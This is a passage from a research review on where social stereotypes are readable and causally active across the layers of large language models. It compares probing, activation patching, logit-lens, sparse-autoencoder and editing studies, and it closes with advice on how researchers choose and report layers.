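In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested this kind of transfer more systematically. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which users state their gender, race and class, with two categories for each. The prompts also mention someone else with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages. At every layer, they normalised the last token's vector and trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on it.

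Mentioning a neighbour makes the task harder because both "rich" and "poor" appear in the prompt. A classifier that counts single words would struggle, but one that counts word pairs could use "I'm poor". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't report a text-only baseline, so we can't tell from the scores on these prompts how much information the model adds beyond the wording.

They describe the best layers as intermediate:

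| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUC at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13 of 24 | 0.54 | 0.990 |
| OLMo2-1B | 13 of 16 | 0.81 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 of 40 | 0.83 | 0.999 |

The paper gives the number of layers in GPT-OSS 20B as 24 in one place and 28 in another. The correct number is 24, so the relative depth is 0.54, not 0.46.

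They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to users who mention only a name or an occupation. In Magistral, the AUC was 0.989 for predicting gender from first names and 0.984 for predicting race from last names, with US Census data as the reference. Across 50 occupations, the Spearman correlation between the gender probe's average output and the share of women in the job was 0.866 in Qwen, 0.823 in GPT-OSS and 0.785 in Magistral. The class probe's output followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.701 in GPT-OSS, 0.430 in Magistral and 0.396 in Qwen.

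This is stronger evidence than the scores on the training task. A text classifier trained on "I'm a woman" would have learned nothing about "nurse", so the link must come from the model. That link may still be a simple one between words, because the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman" could already be related. A layer-0 probe on the names and occupations would show how much the later layers add.

OLMo's gender readings for occupations also correlate at 0.795 with the share of women among people described as doing those jobs in a sample of its public training data. This fits the idea that the model learned the associations from its training text, although a correlation can't prove it.

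The best layers in the table are for attributes stated in the prompt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used those prompts to choose one layer per model, then applied that layer to everything else, so their results don't show where the link between nurses and women is easiest to read. It could be readable much earlier, at the word "nurse" itself.

They also used these layers for steering. When they asked a model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, pushing along the race direction moved the answers steadily from one country to the other. Similar pushes changed guesses about the user's first name and neighbourhood. So the directions can affect stereotyped answers, but the experiment didn't compare layers. A strong push can also change an output that doesn't normally depend on that direction.

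In a separate test without probes or steering, GPT-OSS was told only the user's first name and asked to suggest a sport. It recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones.

### Sweeps for associations

Xiao and colleagues looked for associations in the outputs of MLPs rather than in the residual stream. For each of the nine BBQ attributes, they had ChatGPT list biased concepts, such as violence, and write sentences that end with a group. Removing the group from each sentence left about 1,000 prompts like "The violence was carried out by a". At each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-Chat 7B, a small neural network used the MLP output at the last token to predict which group the model would name next.

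The F1 scores tended to rise with depth, then usually dropped in the last two layers. For physical appearance, the nine best layers all lie between 19 and 30, and their F1 scores average 0.92. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the middle and deeper MLP layers encode most of the associations.

The rise is less striking than it sounds. The average for physical appearance over all 32 layers is 0.85, so the 23 layers outside the top nine must still average about 0.82. A probe should also do better closer to the output, because the labels are the model's own next-token probabilities, which come from the last layer. The target is therefore the model's answer, although the paper calls it an association. This makes the setup more like Alain and Bengio's probing of image networks than a search for a concept that the researchers defined separately.

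The way the researchers split the prompts into training and validation sets may also have raised the scores. Each concept appears in about ten sentences, which were not kept together in the same set. A probe could therefore use what it learned from one sentence about violence to predict which group the model names in another.

The score for race averages 0.39 across all layers. Xiao and colleagues say the low score is likely due to class imbalance, because attributes with more groups had more uneven labels. Having more groups also makes a correct guess less likely, and they report no guessing baseline for race or appearance. We therefore can't conclude from the gap between 0.39 for race and 0.85 for appearance that the model encodes race less strongly.

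Race might still behave differently from other attributes. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measured how well attention heads in one model reflect real differences in opinion between demographic groups. For groups defined partly by age or education, the results were stable across prompts. For groups defined by race and religion, the correlation at the best head was 0.16 with one prompt template and 0.45 with another, so testing only one template could make race look either almost absent or fairly well encoded.

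Probe accuracy also doesn't closely track BBQ scores. The probes for disability are among the more accurate, yet the model's answers about disability lean slightly against the stereotype, with an $s_{\mathrm{DIS}}$ of −5%. For physical appearance, the score is +14%. A high F1 score shows that the probe can predict which group the model will name, whether or not that prediction matches a human stereotype.

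Xiao and colleagues then altered the MLP outputs in the nine highest-scoring layers until the probes gave every group a similar probability. On average, this reduced BBQ bias by 84% in disambiguated contexts and 80% in ambiguous ones, but it also lowered accuracy on BBQ by 3.6%. They varied the number of layers from 6 to 12 but always chose the highest-scoring ones, so they didn't test whether the change would work as well in lower-scoring layers.

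Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, developed a probe for preferences that a model declines to state. They asked 13 models which of two words is more positive and took the vectors $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ at the two words. The probe is a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking:

$$P(\alpha \text{ preferred to } \beta) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot (h_\alpha - h_\beta)\big).$$

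The probe gives each word a score, $\theta \cdot h$, and predicts that the word with the higher score wins the comparison. Tang and colleagues trained it on harmless pairs of actions, emotions and numbers, then applied it to nationalities, religions, political views and job titles with "male" or "female" in front. In Mistral 7B, European countries scored higher than African ones in 65.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

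On the harmless pairs, layers at 30% to 60% of the depth were the most accurate, averaging 95% compared with 84% elsewhere. The best layer was on average at 49% of the depth, so the researchers used each model's middle layer to compare social groups. They had no correct answers for those comparisons, so they couldn't check whether the middle layer was also best there. Even some harmless tasks have no meaningful peak. For emotions, the probe's accuracy in GPT-J averages 100% over the layers, so no layer is clearly better than the others.

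Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, measured associations without training a classifier. They used warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. For each dimension, they averaged the vectors of words for its high end, such as "friendliness", and subtracted the average for its low end to get a direction. They then measured where 100 typically female and 100 typically male names fall along each direction.

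Averaged over all layers, most of the 12 models placed female names higher on warmth and male names higher on competence. In the models examined layer by layer, the bias was fairly consistent through the network, though the first and last layers sometimes reversed it. Names are single words with strong associations of their own, so it makes sense that the bias doesn't appear only in the middle layers.

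In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) found a different pattern in BERT, RoBERTa and other encoder models. They used Voita and Titov's description length measure to test how easily a probe can learn a person's gender from a biography. The signal weakened through most of the layers, then rose to its highest level in the last one.

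Near the low point of the gender signal, usually close to the end of the model, a copy with random weights gave a stronger signal than the trained model. Biographies are full of words like "she" and "his", and random layers can pass these on without learning anything about gender. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the models first abstract away from gender and then reintroduce it. Alternatively, the last layer may make individual words easier to read again because these models were trained to predict hidden words, including pronouns.

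They define bias as how much more readily gender can be extracted from the model than from the random copy. By this definition, a model counts as biased if it recognises the subject of a biography as a woman because the text says "she". The probe predicts a demographic attribute, so the late peak does not show where the model links women to particular occupations.

### How wide "intermediate" is

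The table orders the sweeps by relative depth as far as their results allow.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Model | Best relative depth | Vector | Baseline or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Preference between harmless words | 13 models | 0.49 on average | Last token of each word | Three other prediction methods |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Stated attribute | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B | 100% accuracy before 0.50 | Last token of an added sentence | None beyond chance |
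| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Stated attribute | Magistral, GPT-OSS, OLMo2, Qwen3 | 0.50 to 0.83 | Last token | None beyond chance |
| Xiao and colleagues | Group the model names next | Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.59 to 0.94 (appearance) | MLP output at the last token | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Attribute of a simulated user | Llama-2-Chat 13B | Rises with depth | Last token of an added sentence | Text-only floor, added later by Garg |
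| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | Gender in a biography | BERT, RoBERTa and others | 1.00 | One vector per biography | Copy with random weights |
| Lauscher and colleagues | Writer's age or gender | RoBERTa, DeBERTa | Mostly higher layers, small differences | Average of all tokens | Grammaticality task |
| Schuster and colleagues | Warmth and competence of names | 12 models, some of them by layer | No clear peak | Average over a word's tokens | Significance tests |

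Tang and colleagues use "middle" for layers at 30% to 60% of the model's depth, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti use "intermediate" for their best layers, at 50% to 83%. The "middle and deeper" layers in *Fairness Mediator* reach 94%. Together these labels cover almost two thirds of a model's depth, but the early peak in *It's How You Ask*, at 18%, lies outside all of them.

Differences in method can't explain the whole range. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same prompts, token and type of probe for all four models, and the best layer still ranged from halfway to five sixths of the way up. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the models. But the AUC in Qwen was 0.999, so many layers there could be almost equally good, and a tiny difference could decide which one scores highest.

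None of these studies reported its own text-only floor. The floor matters most for Chen and colleagues, because it nearly matches their probes, and it would probably be high for prompts that state the attribute outright. It matters less for the tests on names, occupations and hobbies, since those words never appeared with a label in training. The best evidence that models hold stereotype associations therefore comes from transfer tests at a few chosen layers, while most of the full sweeps measured stated attributes or the model's next word. Testing whether an attribute becomes readable before the stereotypes attached to it would require probing for both at every layer of the same model, using the same token and comparable texts.

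## Whether the readable layers are the ones that matter

A layer sweep can't show which layers introduce a stereotype or most affect the answer. When researchers have changed parts of a model, they have found strong effects in early layers, at the word for an occupation or group, and in late layers, at the last token before the model answers. Probes often do best in the layers between. However, each type of experiment favours certain layers by design, so the results depend on the method.

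### Patching, ablation and the logit lens

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, so it needs two inputs that lead to different outputs. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. Its measure, $y$, is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun ("he" for a nurse) divided by that of the stereotypical one ("she"). After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ is 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ is 13.1.

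To measure how much of this difference passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it had for "man":

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1\right].$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activation, and the average runs over many sentences and occupations. If the swap doubles $y$ from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect is 1. Changing the word itself has an effect of about 93.

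Exact patching takes a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(\ell) \approx \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corr}}}\, m \cdot \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corr}}\big).$$

The "clean" run should give the correct answer, and the "corrupted" run receives the patch. The vector $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The margin $m$ is the correct option's logit (its score before the softmax) minus that of its strongest competitor. The gradient gives the rate at which $m$ changes with each coordinate of $a_\ell$, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant between the two activations. If it doesn't, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if $m = \max(0, a)$ and patching moves $a$ from −1 to 2, the true effect is 2, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at −1 is zero.

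Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. A large change in the output shows that the model was relying on that component, but a small change is as ambiguous as it was for deleted layers.

The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, as Geva and colleagues did in their study of factual recall:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U,$$

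where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Unlike patching and ablation, the lens changes nothing in the model. It is a readout like a probe, but with fixed weights, and it can only detect information that already points towards particular output words.

### The token matters as much as the layer

Suppose a researcher patches the whole residual stream vector from "The man said that" into "The nurse said that". The effect at the first and last layers follows from the architecture:

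| Position patched | Effect at layer 0 | Effect at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The word that differs ("nurse") | Full | None |
| The final token ("that") | None | Full |
| All positions | Full | Full |

At layer 0, the vectors for "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" differ only at the second word, so patching that word's vector is the same as changing the word. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final position alone, so patching the vector at "nurse" has no effect on the prediction. If the researcher patches every position at any one layer, the rest of the run is identical to the run on "The man said that".

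So patching at the occupation word has more effect in early layers, and patching at the final token has more effect in late ones. The informative part of either curve is the depth at which it changes, because attention moves the information from the occupation word to the final token there. The results of patching only part of a layer, such as its MLP output, are less predictable and so can reveal more.

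### Two peaks in three models

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* compares probing with attribution patching on MBBQ, which covers six social categories in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one item, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. The question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is the grandson, and the stereotyped answer is the grandfather.

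To train the probe, the researchers added one of these two answers to the context and question. At each layer, they averaged the vectors over the whole text and trained a logistic regression to predict which answer the text contained. To measure influence, they used attribution patching on the residual stream.

| Model | Layers | Probe peak | Macro-F1 at the peak | Peak influence | Gap, share of depth |
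|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Layer 15 | 0.845 | Final layer | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layers 21–23 | 0.894 | Final layer | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Layers 21–23 | 0.899 | Final layer | 48% |

The probe result is fairly robust. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, and a heavier penalty lowered the scores without changing which layer scored highest. Scores rose clearly above the shuffled baseline only from about layer 8, so no single word seems to give away the label. Scores varied more between social categories than between languages, with socioeconomic status the easiest to read and sexual orientation the hardest.

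What the probe detects is less clear, because the stereotyped answer in these items is also the wrong one. A probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer agrees with the context, without any information about stereotypes. Items whose context confirms the stereotype would help distinguish these possibilities. If the text said that the grandfather was struggling, a probe for stereotypes should still group "grandfather" with the stereotyped answers, while a probe for agreement should group it with the correct ones. The results for OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, are consistent with either explanation. Its peak macro-F1 was 0.757 in English but averaged 0.556 in the other three languages, perhaps because it processed the texts less well.

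The influence peak comes partly from how influence is measured. If the patch covers only the final token, patching the last layer must produce the full effect. If the patch covers all positions, the exact effect is the same at every layer, and any differences in the estimates come from errors in the gradient approximation. These errors should be smallest at the last layer, where only a normalisation and one matrix remain before the output.

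Since influence peaks at the final layer in all three models, the gap is just the distance from the probe's peak to the end of the model. Llama's 53% gap means its probe peaks at 47% of the depth. The point where influence begins is more informative, and it comes before the probe's peak in every model, at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in the other two. Influence also builds gradually. In Llama, the average absolute score is 0.394 at the final layer and 0.237 across all layers. The most readable layers therefore seem to influence the output, though the estimated influence is larger in later layers.

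The two measures also use different contrasts. The probe compares texts that already contain an answer. One version of the attribution test compares contexts with and without the deciding evidence, before the model has answered. The other version compares stereotypical and counter-stereotypical targets. Its scores for the late layers were consistently negative, which the researchers take as a sign that these layers push the prediction away from the stereotype. Because the contrasts differ, even a perfectly measured gap between the peaks would not show how many layers lie between where a piece of information is represented and where it affects the output.

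### Removing single features

*Tracing Stereotypes* also uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for units smaller than a layer. An SAE is a network trained to reconstruct an activation vector as a combination of features from a large dictionary. Ideally, only a few features are active at once, which makes it easier to tell what each one represents.

The researchers used four existing sets of SAEs. They selected features that responded differently to the stereotyped answer and the alternative, such as "grandfather" and "grandson". They then switched off these features in the residual stream one at a time and measured the change in bias on SHADES, a separate stereotype benchmark. Negative numbers mean less bias.

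| SAE set | Model | Features active at once | Average change in bias | Tests with a significant reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 of 32,768 | −0.055 | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | 158 of 16,384 | −0.016 | 3.1% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | 10,827 of 32,768 | +0.0002 | 1.8% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | 26,893 of 32,768 | −0.0008 | 4.3% |

At the usual 5% threshold, about 2.5% of tests would show a significant reduction by chance, and only Llama-Scope is far above that rate. The average effect is close to zero in the two sets where a third or more of the dictionary is active at once. Removing one of thousands of active features should make little difference, so these results are weak evidence about whether a sparser description of the same models would contain influential features. The sets also differ in their training data, and the researchers caution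 that they can't separate the causes.

Of the selected Llama-Scope features, 139 had a published description, and 123 of those descriptions matched the social category that the feature came from. Many refer to gendered pronouns, family roles, body weight or mental illness, which look more like demographic attributes than associations between a group and a trait. Switching off the selected features didn't reliably reduce bias. For disability, it increased bias by 0.280 on average with Llama-Scope features and reduced it by 0.090 with Gemma-Scope features.

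A feature's depth poorly predicted whether removing it would raise or lower bias. Depth slightly predicted the size of the effect. In Llama-Scope, removing features in later layers had somewhat smaller effects, with correlations of −0.19 and −0.12 in two groups of features, which is the opposite of the trend in the attribution scores. This is another reason to doubt that stereotypes matter most in the final layer.

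Between 6% and 18% of the features had a similar effect in each language tested, meaning the effect's standard deviation across languages was less than half its average size. No feature passed the same test across social categories. The researchers had selected each feature for one category, which makes general features harder to find, but the result doesn't support the idea of a single "bias" feature that could be switched off.

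### Early effects at the occupation word

The evidence for early layers comes mostly from sentences about occupations. Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the occupation word and found the strongest effects in the embedding and the first layer. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, even changing the word had almost no effect on the pronouns, so the association between occupations and pronouns comes from training. But patching at that word should produce an early peak, because the effect there should generally shrink as attention copies the information elsewhere. A small second rise in the middle layers is therefore more surprising.

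Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a stronger test by patching only the MLP outputs, leaving the original word's embedding in place. They saved the outputs for "wrestler" and "nanny", then copied them into sentences with occupations of the opposite stereotype, such as "The doctor said that". Patching layers 1 to 5 at the occupation word reversed the preference between "he" and "she" in 75% of samples for LLaMA-3-8B and 73% for Mistral-7B. The effect was weaker in LLaMA-2-7B. Some failures involved occupations split into several tokens, such as "entrepreneur", and patching all the tokens reversed the preference in those cases.

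The early MLPs can therefore override the embedding. It is less certain that they add gender as a separate association, because early MLPs also help to assemble words and recall facts about them. The patch may instead replace the occupation itself, turning the doctor into a nanny. Prakash and Lee checked 20 continuations per model and found that the text still fitted the original occupation in 75% of cases for LLaMA-2-7B, 55% for Mistral and only 40% for LLaMA-3-8B, where the patch had worked best. They counted ambiguous and nonsensical texts as failures, so the original occupation may have survived more often. Swapping in another occupation with the same stereotype would be a useful control, because it should change the occupation but not the pronoun.

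A single example suggests that the early layers also add associations to objects. Given the prompt "Washing the dishes is the duty of the", LLaMA-3-8B predicts words like "wife" and "maid". When Prakash and Lee replaced the layer-1 MLP output at "dishes" with the one for "road", the top predictions became words like "residents" and "municipality". With the output for "car", they included "owner", "driver" and "man". This result is ambiguous in the same way, because the patch may replace the object itself along with its associations.

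Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used a related method called causal tracing. They added noise to the embeddings of a sentence, which disrupts the model's preference for one pronoun, then restored selected activations to their original values. With bias defined as $b = |P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})|$, the effect of an activation is

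$$\text{indirect effect} = b_{\text{noisy, restored}} - b_{\text{noisy}}.$$

They averaged this over 1,000 sentences in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. The effect was strongest in the MLPs of the lowest layers at the last token of the occupation word, and in the attention of the top layers at the final word. When they held the MLPs at their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers no longer brought back the bias. This shows that the early effect depends on the MLPs and isn't only the restored word passing through. The tracing is coarse, though, because they restored MLPs and attention in windows of ten layers.

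Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *BIASEDIT* that went beyond occupations. They added noise to words for gender or race in 500 StereoSet sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", and measured the difference in log probability between the stereotypical sentence and its opposite. In GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers, MLPs mattered much more than attention in roughly layers 0 to 5 for gender and 0 to 10 for race. In the upper layers, the most influential position was the token just before the trait word, where the model predicts "soft".

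### From the word to the answer

Attention has to carry the association from the occupation word to the place where the model predicts a pronoun. Vig and colleagues found that the attention heads with the largest effects were in GPT-2's middle layers. In the small version, ten heads had the same effect as all 144 together, and the first six their search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12.

But Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, found the most important heads mostly in the last four layers of the same model. Five of the top ten heads were the same across all three of their search methods. They suggest that the datasets explain the difference from the earlier study. Vig and colleagues used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation depends on whether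 "she" refers to the nurse or the farmer. Chintam and colleagues used "The nurse said that", where the model only has to choose a pronoun, and intervened at the final token. So even within one small model, which heads matter most for gender bias depends on the task.

In larger models, the copying seems to be spread over many heads. Prakash and Lee first patched up to 100 individual heads, which did not reverse the pronoun preference. They then patched the attention output of every layer up to layer 20 that contained one of the 90 highest-ranked heads. This covered 15 to 18 layers on average and reversed the preference in 80% of samples for LLaMA-3-8B, about 70% for LLaMA-2-7B and under 50% for Mistral. Including layers up to 25 raised the rate to 85% for LLaMA-2-7B and 83% for Mistral. Patching so many layers shows that attention carries the information, but does little to narrow down where.

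Late MLPs had much less effect on the choice of pronoun. Patching them from layer 21 upward at the final token left the preference unchanged in 93% of samples for LLaMA-3-8B, 97% for Mistral and all samples for LLaMA-2-7B. The logit lens showed the stereotyped preference in over 70% of samples by layer 20 or 22 of 32, depending on the model. So for simple pronouns, the choice is often fixed by about two thirds of the way through the layers.

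Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli, in *Prompt-based Bias Control in Large Language Models*, applied the logit lens to StereoSet items about race. They asked three chat models to fill in a blank and compared the probabilities of the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated words. With no preference, each word would get about a third. The stereotypical word's average share, in per cent, was:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Second-to-last layer | Last layer | Average over all layers |
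|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 32.9 | 59.0 | 63.2 | 40.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.4 | 34.6 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 43.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.5 | 31.2 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 48.6 |

The averages give a rough idea of where the share rises. If it jumped in a single step from a third to its second-to-last value, the jump would come about 60% to 70% of the way through the model. A gradual rise would have to start earlier.

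The middle layers may already represent stereotype information in a form the lens can't read, despite the flat first half. In Llama's middle layer, the unrelated word gets 33.7%, slightly more than either of the others, so the lens can't detect there that "soft" fits a sentence about girls better than "fish" does. The late rise therefore shows when the content starts to favour particular output words. The SAE features in *Tracing Stereotypes* follow the same trend. In Llama-Scope, the share of features whose direction closely matches an output token rises from 4.8% at layer 11 to 74.7% at layer 31. The trend may depend on the SAEs, though, because only 8.8% of all the selected features in Llama-Multi, which uses the same model, match a token this closely, compared with 46.9% in Llama-Scope.

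### Where edits work

If early MLPs create the bias, changing them should remove it. Cai and colleagues tested this by editing the MLP weights so that occupation words would lead to equal probabilities for "he" and "she". They edited six layers at a time. The table gives the average difference between the two probabilities, in percentage points, on a set of occupation sentences:

| Model | Unedited | Layers 3–8 | Middle layers | Top layers |
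|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama 7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama 13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Early edits worked best in all three models, though only slightly better than middle ones in Llama 13B. Cai and colleagues take this as confirmation that the bias comes from the early MLPs. But they edit the vector at the occupation word, and by the top layers attention has already copied most of the relevant information to other tokens. A top-layer edit at the final token might have worked much better.

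Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the best layers to edit may not be the ones that tracing points to. Their tracing pointed to the lower MLPs, but they got their best debiasing from editing the last three blocks of GPT2-medium and Mistral 7B, the last two of Llama 3 8B and the second-to-last of Gemma 2B. In Llama 3, the share of gender items where the model preferred the stereotype fell from 72% to 49%, but the model also preferred sensible sentences to meaningless ones 13 percentage points less often. Editing the first blocks generally reduced this preference for sensible sentences even more. They compared only the first three and last three blocks, so their experiment can't show whether editing the middle would have worked better than either.

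Fine-tuning gave mixed results too. Prakash and Lee trained selected parts of each model on sentences with the genders swapped. In LLaMA-3-8B, training the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 lowered the bias score on occupation sentences only from 1.00 to 0.99, where 0.5 means no preference. Training the attention heads that copy the association lowered it to 0.65. In Mistral, both approaches worked about equally well, with scores of 0.68 and 0.69. So retraining early MLPs did not always reduce the bias, even where they had a large effect in the patching experiment.

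These results are compatible with an early origin, because a late edit can cancel an association that arrived from earlier layers. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a bias starts. Chintam and colleagues cite a similar result for facts from Hase and colleagues, who found that the locations identified by causal tracing did not predict where edits would succeed.

### A possible three-stage account

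One account that could reconcile most of these findings is that early MLPs add associations at the word for the group or occupation, middle layers combine them with the rest of the text and make the result readable, and late layers turn it into an answer.

The first stage has the best support. Patching and causal tracing both point to early MLPs, in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA-3. However, some associations may exist before any MLP has run. In GPT-2 small, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* found that a probe on the embeddings alone could tell which of two StereoSet sentences was the stereotypical one with 73% accuracy. A probe on the outputs of all the attention heads also reached about 73%. Some of this accuracy could come from wording, because words like "dirty" are more common in the stereotypical sentences. Still, early MLPs may strengthen an association that the embeddings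 already contain.

There is little direct evidence for the second stage. The mid-layer probe peak in *Tracing Stereotypes* could reflect agreement between the answer and the context. With the "dishes" prompt, patching the MLPs in layers 4 to 15 at the final token could bring "wife" into the top ten predictions, which suggests that these layers help combine the idea of a woman with the grammar of the sentence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't compare layers when steering, so their results aren't evidence for this stage.

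The logit lens results and the important late heads in GPT-2 small fit the third stage, but in the experiments on LLaMA and Mistral, the late MLPs rarely changed which pronoun scored higher. The late layers in those models seem to strengthen an existing preference. Answering a multiple-choice question may depend more on late layers than choosing a pronoun does, because the model also has to match its answer to one of the options.

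The three stages also rest on different kinds of evidence. Most of the early-layer results concern gender and occupations in short English sentences, while the mid-layer probe results concern questions about six social categories in four languages. None of these studies followed one association through all three stages in the same model. That would require probing and patching the same sentences at both the occupation word and the final token.

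### Readable but not expressed

A stereotype can also be readable without having much effect on the output. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* tested this by finding the neurons that its probe relied on most. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the probe's input reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. But when the researcher switched off high-impact neurons in the models themselves, the share of StereoSet items where the model preferred the stereotype fell only from 56.0% to 55.9% in GPT-2 small and from 58.2% to 57.7% in Llama 3.2 1B.

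The paper's explanation is that the bias is spread redundantly over many neurons, so the rest of the model still carries it. That is plausible, since a probe retrained on the remaining neurons might well recover the label. The probe may instead have used features of the wording that have little to do with the model's preference. Either way, the neurons that most affect a probe's predictions are not necessarily the ones that most affect the model's output.

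The title of *Readable, Faithful, Used*, the study of attention heads and group opinions mentioned earlier, names three properties that are often treated as one. A probe may read a signal that doesn't match real differences between groups, or one that the model doesn't use. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (2026) makes a similar distinction about alignment, the training that makes a model's behaviour fit human preferences. A model's answers can become less biased while the gender association remains inside it. Neplenbroek and colleagues found a comparable gap between their probes' readings and the models' answers.

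Instructions can produce this kind of gap too. Cassese and colleagues repeated their test, asking for a word "free from stereotypes". In Gemma 2 9B, the stereotypical word's share fell from 62.5% to 51.4% in the last layer, but only from 82.5% to 81.7% in the second-to-last. In a separate test, human raters found stereotypes in 36% of Gemma's word lists without the request and 14% with it. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the request lowered the share by 7 points in the second-to-last layer and 11 in the last, so much of the change had happened before the final step. In both models, the stereotypical word was still more probable than the anti-stereotypical one at the output.

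## Choosing and reporting layers

A sweep of a 32-layer model produces 33 scores, but most projects then use only one or a few layers. Researchers choose these by convention, by score, or by which tools exist for them. The right choice depends on the purpose, because the layer where a probe detects a stereotype most accurately may be a poor place to look for the stereotype's origin or to change the model's behaviour.

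### Rules for picking a layer

The simplest rule is to fix the layer in advance, usually halfway or two thirds of the way through the model. This can't inflate the score, because the researcher chooses before seeing any results, and it works well when scores vary little between layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) probed a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model for three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment. From three eighths of the depth upward, AUC varied by at most 0.04 for any model and concept, and the study's fixed layers came within 0.006 of the best ones.

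A fixed rule for choosing a layer fails when the property is easiest to read at a different depth. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for gender, race, religion and age, using texts of which only 30% mentioned the attribute. Layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, probably because single words were enough to identify the attribute, whereas the two-thirds rule would have led to layer 8. When every text mentioned the attribute, AUC was close to 1 at all depths, so the choice of layer hardly mattered.

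The last layer is another common but risky default. It was never the best layer on Hai and Li's mixed texts, where switching to the best one raised AUC by 0.9 to 6.0 points. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used activations from the six-layer Pythia-70M to train a classifier on Bias in Bios, a set of biographies labelled by profession and gender. Logistic regression on the final layer never beat chance, "for unclear reasons", so they used the penultimate layer. The appendix that reports this also describes the final layer as only slightly worse. A fitting problem seems more likely than missing information, since the final layer would otherwise have to erase nearly everything that separates nurses from professors. Standardising the activations and trying another optimiser would help test this.

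Choosing the layer that scores best on validation data tailors the choice to the model and the property, but it also lets any flaw in the validation texts affect the choice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), this procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B for two of the probes. The researchers considered these unusually early, so they used layers 22 and 36 instead and reported the early layers as controls. If the validation texts share a surface cue with the training texts, the best-scoring layer may just be the one where that cue is easiest to read. Validation texts with different wording make this less likely.

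Layers can also nearly tie on validation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks ties by taking the earliest of the top-scoring layers. In *Legible Failures* (2026), the chosen layer ranged from 49% to 92% of the way up the model, and in 10 of 16 models it changed with the random seed.

When probe accuracy is nearly flat across the top layers of the curve, it makes more sense to report a band of layers than a single best layer. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), probe accuracy on a 70B model stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so the exact position of the 0.866 peak means little. The researcher should choose the band by a rule, such as including every layer within one standard error of the best.

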